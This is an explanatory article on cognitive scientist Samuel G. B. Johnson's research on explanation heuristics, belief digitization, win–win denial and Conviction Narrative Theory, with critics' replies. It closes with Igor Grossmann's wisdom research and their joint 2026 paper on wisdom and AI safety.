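# Samuel G. B. Johnson: from the psychology of explanation to wise AI

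## Career and early research on explanation

Samuel G. B. Johnson is a cognitive scientist at the University of Waterloo. He studies how people work out why things happen, and how they make decisions when they do not know the probabilities. People interested in AI safety read him because he is first author of a 2026 proposal, written with the psychologist Igor Grossmann and nine others, to make AI systems safer by giving them the reasoning skills found in human wisdom. Most of his research is about human beings. An online bibliography, *Samuel G. B. Johnson*, lists conference papers on causal judgment and explanation from 2013 onward. Its first entry on AI is the first version of the proposal, from 2024.

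Johnson took a bachelor's degree at Northwestern University and completed a PhD in psychology at Yale under Frank Keil in May 2017. His research group at Waterloo, the Decision, Inference, and Cognitive Economics (DICE) Lab, lists his later posts in order: postdoctoral training at University College London, jobs at the universities of Bath and Warwick, and then Waterloo. The exact dates are less clear, but a manuscript last revised in April 2018 places him at Bath's School of Management. In a September 2022 job notice, the University of Waterloo (2022) mentioned a new assistant professor of cognitive psychology who had joined in July; Johnson fits the description, though he is not named. His Waterloo profile gives his rank as assistant professor, but its publication list seems to date from about 2022. He still directed the lab when it advertised its *Summer Internship in the Cognitive Science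 of Decision Making* (2026).

### The dissertation

Explanatory reasoning means inferring what caused or accounts for an observation. A doctor does this with symptoms and a juror with evidence. A listener does something similar when working out what a speaker meant. In *Cognition as Sense-Making* (2017), Johnson asked whether the mind uses one set of methods for all such tasks or a separate method for each. Psychologists had mostly studied these tasks separately, while Bayesians treated them all as the same calculation, in which a person holds beliefs with degrees of confidence and updates them by the laws of probability. Johnson agreed with the Bayesians that the tasks share mechanisms, but argued that these are largely heuristics, rules of thumb that give an answer from little information and without full analysis.

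Johnson divided explanation into five steps. Something prompts the search for an explanation, and the reasoner then thinks of candidates, evaluates them, compares them, and adopts one or looks for more evidence. Most of the dissertation's 38 studies are about the evaluation step. The dissertation won a Glushko Dissertation Prize, a $10,000 award that the Cognitive Science Society gives to up to five new PhDs a year.

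One of the heuristics deals with evidence that nobody has checked. Johnson illustrates it with a crime. If Professor Plum is guilty, there will be a dent in the candlestick. If Colonel Mustard is guilty, there will be the same dent and also mud on the carpet. The detectives find the dent, but someone cleaned the floor before they could look for mud. If the two men were equally likely suspects beforehand, they still are. Earlier experiments had nonetheless found that people lean toward Plum, whose guilt predicts only the dent. Johnson proposed that people guess what the missing evidence would have shown. Most carpets are clean, so they assume this one probably was too, and they count that against Mustard.

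To test this, he recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded 32 who failed check questions. In one problem, participants diagnosed a robot with two equally common possible faults. One fault always switched on a first signal, and the other always switched on both that signal and a second one. The first signal was on, but nobody knew whether the second was. Some participants also learned that the second signal was on in 5, 35, 65 or 95 percent of robots in general, with a different percentage for each problem they solved.

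This percentage has no bearing on the diagnosis. If nearly every robot has the signal on, something other than these faults must usually be causing it, and seeing it would not help to tell the faults apart. Participants still used the percentage. On a scale from −5 (surely the first fault) to 5 (surely the second), their average answers rose with it, from −1.95 to −1.25, 0.86, and 2.80. Other participants learned the general frequency of the signal they already knew to be on, and their averages stayed between −0.50 and −1.18.

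Seeing four different percentages may have prompted people to respond to the number itself. Johnson therefore ran a second study with 300 participants, each of whom saw one percentage in a medical version of the problem. The effect was still statistically reliable but much smaller, with the average moving from −0.64 at 25 percent to 0.20 at 75 percent. It remained when he adjusted for people's beliefs about how common each disease was and whether the symptoms tended to occur together. The guessing seems to be real, but its effect is probably smaller than the first experiment suggested.

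### Simple and complex explanations

Suppose a patient is sneezing and has a stomach ache. A cold would be a simple explanation. Allergies together with a stomach virus would be a more complex one. Two quantities decide between them. The prior probability of an explanation is how likely it was before anyone saw the evidence, and colds are more common than the combination of allergies and a stomach virus. Goodness of fit, which statisticians call the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the explanation were true. Here the combination does better, since a cold does not usually upset the stomach. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

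odds for the simple explanation = (prior of simple ÷ prior of complex) × (fit of simple ÷ fit of complex)

In an invented example of the trade-off, the single cause has a prior of 0.10 and a fit of 0.5, while the two causes together have a prior of 0.01 and a fit of 0.9. The odds are (0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9), or about 5.6 to 1 in favor of the single cause. The two causes fit the evidence better, but they coincide so rarely that the single cause is still more probable. It would become less probable only if its fit dropped below 0.09.

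People seldom know the probabilities needed to compare explanations. In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) proposed that people instead use two opposing heuristics. They treat simplicity, meaning fewer causes, as a sign of a high prior probability, and complexity as a sign of a good fit to the evidence. Both heuristics are generally sensible, because fewer causes require fewer coincidences and more causes have more chances to produce each piece of evidence.

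Johnson and colleagues propose two heuristics that use the same cue, complexity, rather than a single rule that favors some medium level of it. They argue that no fixed level would suit every problem, and that people lack the information and memory to calculate the best level each time. With two heuristics, a reasoner can give more weight to one or the other as the situation requires.

Their first study tested whether both exist. Eighty people, nine of whom the researchers later excluded, read about elves with invented ailments. One infection could cause both feverish muffets and wrinkled ears; two other diseases could each cause one of these symptoms. To test priors, half the participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the single infection or both diseases. Their average answer was −2.19 on a scale from −5 (simple) to 5 (complex). To test fit, the others judged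 whether an elf with the infection or an elf with both diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. Their average was 1.41, on the complex side. The story gave no probabilities, so people seem to have based both answers on the number of causes.

The researchers next predicted that the preference for simple explanations would weaken when causes produce their effects only some of the time. If every disease always causes its symptoms, both explanations fit perfectly and the complexity heuristic does not apply. In the second study, 66 people (after exclusions) diagnosed aliens under four conditions. The researchers chose how often each disease caused its symptoms so that the two explanations fit about equally well. For instance, when each of the paired diseases caused its symptom 90 percent of the time, the single disease caused both symptoms 80 percent of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 is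 about 0.8. The average preference was −3.81 when causes always worked, and −3.00, −2.50 and −2.48 as they became less reliable.

Johnson and colleagues considered whether people had simply favored the bigger number, since the complex option came with higher percentages (90 against 80, then 80 against 65, then 70 against 50). They argue that this would have produced equally large drops at every step, whereas the preference hardly moved at the last one. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because the gap between the percentages grows by ten points at the first step and by five at each of the next two. Favoring the bigger number would therefore also predict the largest drop first, and only the flat final step counts clearly against this explanation.

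A third study used the words "always" and "sometimes" instead of percentages. Participants divided 100 percent among explanations with one, two and three causes. On average, they gave the single cause 67.9 percent when causes always worked and 62.6 percent when causes sometimes worked. Both figures exceed a benchmark of 54.4 percent, which assumes that each additional cause multiplies the probability by the same factor. In the dissertation, Johnson called this benchmark "normative", meaning the correct answer, but the journal article describes it as a reference point that is "not necessarily normative". The study provides modest support, because the difference between the conditions was only just significant (p = .044) and the researchers had excluded 60 of 159 participants.

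The last two studies replaced the elves with four kinds of subject matter. People tend to think that physical events have few causes and social events many, so Johnson and colleagues expected a stronger preference for simple explanations in physics. They asked 240 people about priors and fit separately in the fourth study, and asked 479 people for an overall judgment in the fifth. Negative numbers again mean that participants favored the simple explanation.

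| Subject | Prior | Fit | Verdict, causes always work | Verdict, causes sometimes work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Biological | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Artifacts | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

The ordering is as predicted, and the fifth study extends the effect of unreliable causes well beyond diseases. In the social row, people gave simple explanations no advantage in the priors and complex ones a clear advantage in the fit, so their verdicts should have favored complexity, but they favored simplicity. The researchers suggest that the percentages in the fifth study, which they needed to equalize the fit, discouraged people from using the complexity heuristic. That is plausible, but it means the theory does not yet predict how the two heuristics combine.

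Johnson's dissertation also found evidence for a complexity heuristic in a very different task. He showed people scatter plots and asked which of four curves, from a straight line to a wavy fourth-degree curve, best captured the relationship. Seventy-five people chose curves slightly more complex than the best ones by statistical criteria. He then altered the data so that all four curves fit about equally well, with straight lines fitting very slightly better. People still rated third-degree curves as closer to the points than straight lines, by 54.1 to 51.5 on a 100-point scale. A preference for simplicity alone could not produce this small illusion.

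*Inside Ockham's Razor* later described preferences for simplicity as quite robust and the mechanisms behind them as poorly understood. In another set of experiments with 2,820 participants, reported by Neuroscience News in *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, people preferred simple causes when they had no statistics. The preference often shrank and reversed once they learned how reliable and how common the causes were. Johnson's participants kept their preference even when they had percentages, but those percentages concerned fit, and nobody had told them how common each disease was. The results are compatible if people use simplicity as a substitute for missing information about prior probabilities.

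### Belief digitization

Once people have settled on an explanation, they use it to predict what will happen next. Suppose that a furry animal in the distance is 70 percent likely to be a rabbit and 30 percent likely to be a skunk, and that 80 percent of rabbits hop but only 2 percent of skunks do. The chance that it will hop is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 57 percent. Someone who treats the animal as certainly a rabbit will answer 80 percent.

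In *Belief digitization* (2020), Johnson, Merchant and Keil reported eight studies in which people treated uncertain beliefs as either true or false when drawing further conclusions from them. Psychologists had already found this kind of rounding when people sort objects into categories. The name refers to digital bits, which are either 0 or 1, unlike graded probabilities.

The dissertation contains early versions of the experiments. In one, a lake had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. One species of snail could explain both losses, or two other species could explain one each. Participants predicted whether the lake would also have a growth of bacteria. Johnson analyzed the 78 people who consistently preferred the single species. Their average estimate was 50.7 percent when bacteria "occasionally" accompanied that species and 71.7 percent when bacteria "usually" did. When bacteria usually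 accompanied the other two species instead, the estimate did not rise above 50.7 percent; it was 48.5 percent.

Perhaps these people thought the alternative too unlikely to matter. In a follow-up, Johnson asked for probabilities, and those who favored the single species gave the alternative 34 percent on average. They ignored it all the same. The fairest test of whether people can do better came when he supplied every number. The two explanations had chances of 65 and 35 percent, and bacteria had a chance of either 80 or 20 percent under each:

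| Chance of bacteria under the likelier / less likely explanation | Correct answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 20% | 34.3% |
| 80% / 20% | 59% | 64.8% |
| 20% / 80% | 41% | 48.0% |

Here the less likely explanation did change people's predictions, but by about 14 points rather than the correct 21. So people can weigh both possibilities and understand that both are relevant, but they do not spontaneously weigh both when the problem gives only vague words. The wording may be part of the difficulty, since "occasionally" produced estimates of around 50 percent.

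Johnson and a student, Faith Hill, found the same pattern in financial forecasts. Participants read that a foreign government had a 70 percent chance of raising public spending and a 30 percent chance of cutting it. They predicted that the US stock market would gain 3.57 percent when it was likely to rise only if spending went up, but 0.37 percent when it was likely to rise only if spending went down. The second figure was nearly the same as their prediction when a rise was unlikely either way. Investing experience made no difference. Participants may have been naming the single most likely outcome instead of an average over the possibilities, which would be a reasonable reading of the question, but Johnson argues that nearly everyone would have had to read it that way to produce this result.

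### Human rationality and the limits of vignettes

Johnson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Peter Lipton between the likeliest explanation and the "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. Johnson argues that people judge explanations partly by their loveliness, including their simplicity, and that this ordinarily leads them to likely explanations. He therefore does not conclude from this research that people are irrational.

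Johnson defends digitization as a way to save mental effort. Someone trying to foresee an interest-rate decision, Congress's response, a bank's reaction to that response and a regulator's reaction to the bank faces 16 possible sequences, even with only two options at each step. A person can follow only a few of them, and considering just the likeliest option at each step keeps the problem manageable. But if that option has a 70 percent chance every time, the whole sequence has only a 24 percent chance, so a person who treats it as settled will usually be wrong.

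How a question is asked also affects people's judgments. In the dissertation's later experiments, the bias against explanations with unverified predictions disappeared when people had to make a choice that depended on the diagnosis. It returned when they judged one possible cause at a time, and people who had first committed to a biased judgment mostly made choices consistent with it. A heuristic that misleads people in one format may therefore do little harm in another, so it is risky to infer how rational people are in general from any single experiment.

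Johnson and colleagues support their larger claim, that these heuristics serve people well in everyday life, more with argument than with data. They acknowledge that they had to engineer situations in which people make errors. They used invented diseases to keep participants from relying on what they already knew. But the stories also listed every possible cause, so participants never had to think of an explanation themselves, which is often the hardest part of a real diagnosis. None of these experiments measured how often a preference for simplicity leads a working doctor or investor to the truth.

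Unlike the vignettes, some real problems involve radical uncertainty, in which nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Johnson and colleagues mention geopolitical forecasts and a friend's odd decision as possible cases. Bayes' theorem cannot be applied under such uncertainty, and there is no correct probability to compare with a person's answer. In *Toward a cognitive science of markets* (2019), Johnson applied the idea of people as sense-makers to economics, where radical uncertainty is common. He later helped develop Conviction Narrative Theory in that field, an account of how people choose without probabilities.

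## Economic beliefs and choice without probabilities

During his years in Britain, Johnson's research moved from invented diseases to shops, investors and central banks. His University of Bath profile, copied in Coursalytics' *Sam Johnson*, described his subject as "the cognitive science of markets". In his 2019 article on markets, Johnson named three tools that people use to make sense of economic life: stories, heuristics for judging explanations, and intuitive theories, which are informal ideas about how something works. His dissertation had dealt with the heuristics. Of two later projects, one studied a common intuitive theory of trade and the other studied decisions that people make using stories.

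### Win–win denial

Economists generally hold that a voluntary exchange benefits both parties. If Sally buys a shirt from Tony for $30, she presumably wants the shirt more than the money and he wants the money more than the shirt, or one of them would have refused. In *Win–win denial*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil (2021) reported four studies, and eight more in a supplement, in which people often believed that one or both parties had not benefited from such an exchange.

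In the first study of *Win–Win Denial* (2021), 86 participants read about eight purchases and four barters. They rated each person from −5 (worse off than before) to 5 (better off than before). In the supplement's item-by-item results, sellers averaged about 2.1, buyers 0.69, and people who bartered 0.51. The gap between seller and buyer was widest for a $33,000 Toyota, where the dealer averaged 3.09 and the buyer −0.02. When two neighbors swapped soy sauce for vinegar, 43 percent of participants thought that neither had gained or lost anything.

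Johnson and his coauthors call win–win denial pervasive, and 94 percent of participants rated at least one person as failing to benefit. But each participant had 24 chances to do so. For the average purchase, 55 percent thought both sides had gained, and 30 percent thought the seller had gained while the buyer lost. Denial is common, then, but a majority agreed with the economists on most of the purchases. For barters, only 30 percent thought both sides had gained.

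The researchers proposed two main causes. One is intuitive mercantilism, which means confusing wealth with money. Someone who overvalues money will think that the seller gains and the buyer loses, and will see little point in a barter. The other is a limit on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want. Participants may forget that the buyer had a reason to buy. To test these ideas, the researchers gave new groups of people the same exchanges in different words:

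| Wording | Purchases that left the buyer worse off (of 8) | Average rating, buyers | Average rating, barterers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.53 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Price in hours of work | 1.98 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Price in money and hours | 2.54 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Empty reason ("because she wanted the shirt") | 1.06 | 2.18 | 2.34 |
| Detailed reason | 0.92 | 2.16 | 2.54 |
| How well off does each person believe they are? | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.25 |

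Giving a reason had by far the largest effect. The empty reason added nothing that the purchase did not already imply, yet it raised buyers' average rating by 0.91 standard deviations. In another version, participants who imagined themselves as the buyer rated themselves about as low as they had rated strangers. The researchers infer that people judge a stranger's purchase by asking whether they would want the item themselves.

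The rewordings support mercantilism less well. Stating the price in hours of work moved buyers' ratings in the predicted direction, but the change was not statistically reliable (p = .16 for the number of losing purchases). The effect had been more robust in one of the main studies, where the same people saw both wordings. The researchers also excluded 38 of the 99 people who saw prices in hours, against 17 of the 100 who saw money and hours, so these groups may have differed in more than the wording. The gap between buyers and sellers is better evidence, because a failure to consider people's reasons does not explain it. It appeared in all eight supplementary studies, ranging from 0.56 to 1.26 standard deviations in the number of exchanges that people thought had harmed each side.

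To check whether participants took "better off" to mean "richer", the researchers asked who had "benefited" instead, and the gap remained. They then defined the term to include convenience, health and pleasure, and excluded anyone who misapplied the definition. Of two purchases, the remaining 69 people still thought, on average, that the buyer had lost in 0.83 and the seller in 0.04. For half of the exchanges, they first had to state which item each party preferred. All 69 answered that each party preferred what they received, but they still rated the buyer as worse off about a quarter of the time.

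Johnson and his coauthors consider this inconsistent because they hold that satisfying a person's preferences logically entails a benefit. That is open to question, because a person can want chocolate, one of the purchases, and still be better off without it. But health worries are unlikely to be the main reason people thought buyers had lost. In the first study, more people thought this about a buyer of olive oil (35 percent) than about a buyer of chocolate (28 percent).

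Political views made no difference in the pooled data from 1,188 participants. People who rated their own knowledge of economics higher saw slightly fewer losers, while business and economics majors saw slightly more. Jauernig and Brea Martínez-Collado (2026) later found similar beliefs about more controversial trades. In *Losers and winners*, they asked Americans about the sale of kidneys, surrogate pregnancies and sex work as well as ordinary goods. For both kinds of exchange, most judgments were that one party gained at the other's expense.

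### The burglar's calculation

A shirt sale has two parties, a known price and an obvious outcome. Johnson's work on stories concerns decisions that have none of this clarity. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, begin with a burglar standing outside a house. In standard decision theory, he would give each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Suppose he has a 20 percent chance of being caught, with a utility of −8, and an 80 percent chance of escaping, with a utility of 3:

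expected utility = 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = +0.8

If staying out counts as zero, he should break in. But the answer depends heavily on the chance of capture. The two options are equally good when that chance is 3 in 11, or about 27 percent. At 30 percent, the expected utility of breaking in is −0.3 and he should go home. He therefore needs to know whether the chance is nearer 20 percent or 30, and it is hard to see how he could find out, because he does not know who is awake inside or what they would do.

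Johnson and colleagues argue that radical uncertainty has several sources, both in the world and in the limits of the mind. When a virus mutates or a politician makes an unexpected choice, past frequencies are no longer a guide. People also cannot think of every possible explanation or know in advance which facts will matter. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King on the invention of the wheel. Nobody could have given its probability beforehand, because anyone able to describe the event would already have invented the wheel.

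Utilities raise a similar difficulty, which the authors call fuzzy evaluation. Someone choosing between careers as a clarinetist and a lawyer may find neither clearly better. If the two were exactly equal, a 1 percent raise for the clarinetist would settle the choice. It does not, because the careers are good in different ways and no common scale measures both.

Behavioral economists have long argued that people handle probabilities badly. Johnson and colleagues argue instead that nobody could handle them well under radical uncertainty, because no correct probabilities exist. They do not extend this claim to every decision. In their reply to critics, they accept that standard methods may suit gambles and perhaps even the choice facing a widow inside the burglar's house, but they consider careers, climate policy and pandemics much harder cases. The burglar example is therefore better for showing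 how the standard calculation works than where it fails.

### From fund managers to a general theory

The theory began with David Tuckett of University College London, who has written on both psychoanalysis and finance. Tuckett interviewed 52 professional asset managers in 2007 and 2011. *The role of conviction and narrative in decision-making under radical uncertainty* (Tuckett and Nikolic, 2017) describes one of them, Tristan Cooper, who was considering shares in a large construction company. The price had fallen after a subsidiary disclosed accounting irregularities. Cooper met the chief financial officer, decided the trouble was over, and bought. Six months later the company revealed a second irregularity. Cooper held on at first, then sold after seeing others sell. The shares had dropped about 14 percent by then, and they later recovered.

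Cooper could calculate the cost of the irregularities but not whether there would be more. Tuckett and Nikolic argued that people in his position rely on a "conviction narrative", a story convincing enough to act on about how an action will lead to a gain. They also proposed that such stories help people spot opportunities, imagine outcomes, win support, and stay committed despite doubts.

Most of the framework was therefore in place before the 2023 article, but Tuckett and Nikolic had not defined "narrative" precisely. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett defined it as a mental representation that can combine causes, time order, analogies and good or bad value. Their account of how people choose between narratives drew on Johnson's research, and much of their new evidence came from his experiments. They also described people as imagining futures one at a time, whereas in the 2017 version people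 could rehearse and compare any number of them.

The widow woken by a strange sound first needs to explain it. It could be a burglar or a noisy cat. She uses heuristics to judge which story fits the time of night, the type of sound and how long it lasted. She experiences the result mostly as a feeling that one story is right.

Suppose she settles on the burglar. She then simulates the outcome of each possible action. If she goes to look, she may be attacked. If she stays in bed, she will lose her possessions. If she takes a baseball bat, she may scare the intruder away. She imagines a single future for each action rather than averaging over all the ways it could turn out.

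Next comes affective evaluation, in which her emotional reactions to these imagined futures replace the utilities of the standard theory. Some futures attract her and others repel her, and she picks the action whose future attracts her most. Her reaction may depend on general qualities, such as how pleasant or controllable the situation seems, or on whatever goal is most pressing at the time. Her feelings must also keep her motivated as she goes down the stairs. In an "integrated state", she sticks to her plan but would still notice a meow, whereas in a "divided state" she would ignore any evidence against the burglar.

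The fourth process is communication. The widow may have thought of a burglar because her neighbors had been talking about break-ins, and she can later tell others about her own experience. People usually pass on fragments of a narrative, such as a cause or a memorable analogy, rather than the whole, and a group gradually comes to share many of these fragments. Johnson and colleagues argue that stories that lead to successful actions tend to survive, which helps explain why people often decide reasonably well without probabilities.

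They also admit that nothing guarantees such a result. A story can spread because it is catchy, or because repeating it shows loyalty to a group. Win–win denial, the idea that the seller's gain is the buyer's loss, may be an example. It is simple and widespread, and most economists think it is wrong.

### Evidence from financial forecasts

In a 2022 study by Johnson and Tuckett, participants read about fictitious companies and predicted their share prices. Some companies had recent good news, such as higher earnings, and others had bad news, such as fewer oil discoveries. The news came out before the latest share price. According to standard financial theory, that price already reflects the news, so the news should not affect predictions of further change.

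Johnson and colleagues report that the news strongly affected participants' forecasts. Participants expected a rise of 4.3 percent over two weeks when there was no news, a rise of 10.1 percent after good news, and a fall of 5.9 percent after bad news. The gap between forecasts after good and bad news grew from 16 points at two weeks to 22 points at one year (+16.1 against −5.9 percent). Some participants might have known that real share prices tend to drift in the direction of recent news for a while, but this drift later reverses, so they should have predicted a smaller gap over the longer period. News about next quarter's earnings also had a stronger effect than news about last quarter's, with predicted one-year gains of 17.5 and 14.7 percent respectively. More positive forecasts were associated with greater attraction to the investment, which in turn influenced participants' decisions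 to invest.

These results fit the theory, but they could also come from people who believe that markets absorb news slowly and who hold that belief as probabilities. Johnson and colleagues agree that no single study of this kind establishes that people use narratives, so they rely on several together. In one, participants predicted larger further changes when they read a reason for a price change, especially a reason inside the company, such as a management mistake. In another, participants saw price series with the same start, end and average. They expected a steady trend to continue, but many expected another reversal if the price had already reversed once. A simple habit of extending trends would not produce that difference.

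The interviews with fund managers show that professionals tell such stories about real money. About 90 percent described an exceptional opportunity, and 88 percent gave reasons for dismissing a doubt. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater objected that people may make up their narratives afterwards to justify what they have done. Johnson and colleagues recognize that interviews cannot rule this out, but answer that in many experiments, changing one part of the story, such as a cause or an analogy, changes the later decision. This is a good answer for the experiments, but it does not show how much the managers' stories guided their trades.

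### Critics and replies

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 27 commentaries. The commentators broadly accepted that narratives matter in decisions but disagreed about whether radical uncertainty exists and whether probability theory can handle it.

The philosopher Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, accused Johnson and his co-authors of a double standard. He used the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between "small-world" problems, which have a short list of options and outcomes, and "grand-world" problems, which include everything that could possibly be relevant. Nobody can solve a grand-world problem by calculating probabilities or by comparing every possible narrative. The widow's choice is manageable only because she has narrowed countless possible causes to a burglar and a cat. Greco argued that if she may use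 heuristics to narrow the causes before comparing narratives, she may also use them before calculating probabilities, and could then estimate the chances of each cause.

In reply, Johnson and colleagues sketched how people arrive at a short list of narratives. People take many narratives ready-made from their families and culture, and search their memories for causes and analogies related to what they have observed. Johnson and colleagues agreed that probability theorists can in principle use heuristics too. But they said that in practice these theorists treat heuristics as approximations to an optimal calculation, and that under radical uncertainty there may be no optimum to approximate. They added that people can judge one event more plausible than another without giving a number to either.

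This explains more about where narratives come from, but it does not remove the double standard, because a probability theorist could use the same short list. A ranking is also not always enough. The widow may think a cat more plausible than a burglar and still be wise to take the bat, because she must also consider how serious the less likely possibility is. Greco exempted one argument, the evidence for belief digitization, from his criticism. If people ignore less likely explanations even when they could weigh them, probability theories describe them badly, whatever the size of the problem. The case against those theories therefore depends more on the digitization experiments than on the claim that probabilities are unavailable.

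The objection from Breithaupt, Hicks and colleagues (2023) also concerns digitization. In *High-stakes decisions do not require narrative conviction but narrative flexibility*, they argued that people keep several possible narratives in mind throughout a decision, and that this flexibility helps them. Johnson and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that people consider only one future. In their account, people can consider several in turn, but they then adopt one provisionally and do not weight their predictions by the probability of each. In the digitization experiments, participants felt less confident in their predictions when the explanation they had ignored pointed to a different future, and someone with such doubts can follow one narrative while remaining ready to switch to another.

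The reply narrows the disagreement to whether the alternatives affect the prediction itself. Johnson's own results on this are mixed. Participants gave the less likely explanation some weight when he told them every probability in the lake problem. He could answer that supplying the numbers removes the radical uncertainty. But the 2023 article also lists exceptions, in which people do reason across several possibilities because one of them involves danger or a moral violation. Many high-stakes decisions involve danger, so the exceptions may cover much of what Breithaupt and colleagues had in mind.

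The psychologists Ben Newell and Aba Szollosi asked how people know that they are facing radical uncertainty. If people use narratives only when probabilities are unavailable, they need some way to recognize such situations, and the theory does not explain how they do this. Johnson and colleagues agreed that people would need this ability if the mind handles known risks and radical uncertainty through separate mechanisms, but left open whether it does. For possible answers, they pointed to a commentary by Igor Grossmann and two coauthors, who had suggested that culture, moral norms and individual differences all play a part.

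## Igor Grossmann and the study of wisdom

Grossmann is a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, where he runs the Wisdom and Culture Lab. In *The wisdom in the story* (2023), he, Meyers and Eibach agreed with Johnson that human lives are radically uncertain and that people need narratives to make sense of them. They called this sense-making the hallmark of wisdom. But they also asked whether radical uncertainty might itself be a narrative, and whether ordinary people always consider such narratives irrational.

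Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2023), in *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, accepted part of the first point. The story people tell about their situation can determine whether they calculate. A gambler may decide that a mathematical procedure suits the game, while a policymaker may treat an economic model as literally true and use it where it does not apply. Johnson and his coauthors also agreed that people may hold strong prior beliefs about whether radical uncertainty exists, and doubted that they could change many minds. They still insisted that it is real, and quoted the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the price of copper twenty years ahead.

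Both sides can be right. The situation determines whether anyone can calculate a probability, but people may misjudge the situation, and their judgment determines whether they try. Newell and Szollosi's question about recognizing radical uncertainty therefore matters, and Grossmann had spent years studying skills relevant to it.

### Wisdom research before the collaboration

Grossmann's encyclopedia entry *Wisdom* (2024) describes how Paul Baltes and his team treated wisdom as a pinnacle of mental development, shown in reasoning about life problems with no clear answer. Other researchers wrote questionnaires about traits such as reflectiveness and compassion, though people may give flattering answers about themselves. Grossmann's own work emphasizes the situation, since the same person can reason wisely about one problem and foolishly about another. People also do not uniformly become wiser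 with age.

In 2020, Grossmann and other wisdom researchers proposed the Common Wisdom Model, which bases wisdom on moral aspirations and perspectival metacognition. Metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, and its perspectival part manages and combines different viewpoints. Lees and Young (2020), in *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, welcomed the model as a roadmap for research but thought it incomplete without theory of mind. Johnson's experiments on win–win denial give some support to this criticism. Someone who forgets that a buyer wanted the shirt will misjudge the buyer's interests, even if they are willing to consider them.

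### Learning to be wiser

People often try to become wiser by imitating admired figures or by relying on habits and mental shortcuts. In *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* (2025), Grossmann and Johnson accept that both can help, but argue that they often fail with ill-defined problems and with transformative decisions, which change what a person values.

Simply Psychology's *Thinking About Thinking*, a summary of the article for general readers, gives the example of choosing between a steady job near family and a risky opportunity abroad. A successful emigrant's strategy may not suit someone in different circumstances, and people tend to copy others because of their prestige. Rules of thumb also conflict, such as acting quickly and sleeping on a decision. Radical uncertainty makes these problems worse, because a strategy's past success is weak evidence when conditions are new.

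Grossmann and Johnson recommend improving the ability to reflect on and regulate one's thoughts, goals and emotions. Simply Psychology lists exercises such as arguing against one's own view, keeping a reflective journal, practicing mindfulness and imagining what one would tell a friend with the same problem. Another is self-distancing, which means thinking about oneself from the outside, for instance by using one's own name instead of "I".

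Self-distancing has experimental support. In *Training for Wisdom* (2021), Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues reported two experiments with a total of 555 adults in Canada and the United States. In one, participants kept a diary for a month, writing in either the first or the third person. Those who wrote in the third person later reasoned more wisely about difficult social situations. The researchers registered their predictions after starting to collect data but before analyzing it, so they could not have fitted the predictions to the results.

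Grossmann called this the first empirical evidence that people can train wisdom in daily life, according to the University of Waterloo's *New research shows we can train ourselves to be wise*. But the evidence concerns how people reason about social conflicts. It does not show that the training helps them resolve those conflicts better, or that it helps with a choice like the job abroad. Grossmann and Johnson describe metacognition as promising but "not a cure-all", which seems about right.

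### Two levels of strategy

The first half of *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, develops this position into a general account of human wisdom. The paper defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimization cannot solve. A problem may be intractable because it involves radical uncertainty, involves values with no common scale, is unlike anything the person has met before, or requires more calculation than anyone could carry out.

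People use two levels of strategy to deal with such problems. Object-level strategies produce candidate solutions. They include heuristics, narratives and decision technologies, such as a formula for scoring medical risk. *Navigating the unknown*, a later review by Grossmann and Weststrate, also lists proverbs and admired examples among the cultural tools that supply candidates. People can therefore still imitate a wise person, but they have to judge whether doing so suits the case.

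Metacognitive strategies make that judgment. They have three tasks:

- **Seeking inputs.** Even a simple rule needs information. A political consultant who is planning for an election defeat must check whether he has the relevant facts.
- **Resolving conflicts.** "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" cannot both be followed at once.
- **Monitoring outcomes.** A mother may usually advise her quarreling children to put their relationship before money. She should reconsider if one of them is exploiting the other.

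Six perspectival skills help with these tasks:

| Skill | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Recognizes what they do and do not know |
| Scenario flexibility | Considers different ways a situation could unfold |
| Context adaptability | Notices how a situation resembles or differs from others |
| Epistemic deference | Is willing to defer to other people's expertise |
| Perspective seeking | Draws on several points of view |
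| Viewpoint balancing | Recognizes and reconciles conflicting interests |

The paper's main example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who does not understand a patient's symptoms. Intellectual humility lets her recognize that her usual methods do not fit the case, so she seeks another perspective by calling a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. Two of her rules now conflict, because "trust your judgment" favors her own opinion and "trust knowledgeable experts" may favor his. Context adaptability leads her to ask whether anything unusual about this patient makes his expertise less relevant. She decides it is relevant enough and defers to his view (epistemic deference).

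If the colleague is wrong, Daphne could go through the same steps and harm the patient, so her wisdom depends on correctly judging how far his knowledge applies. Johnson and colleagues name the skill she needs, context adaptability, but do not explain how she exercises it. Choosing a strategy may be as intractable as the original problem. They cite existing theories of how people learn to select strategies, which might supply the missing explanation.

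### What each researcher contributed

Much of the description of intractable problems comes from Johnson's earlier work. His 2023 article on Conviction Narrative Theory discussed radical uncertainty, values that people cannot put on a common scale, and values that change, as when a couple decides to have a first child and parenthood then alters their priorities. Johnson and colleagues also cite that article for narrative thinking.

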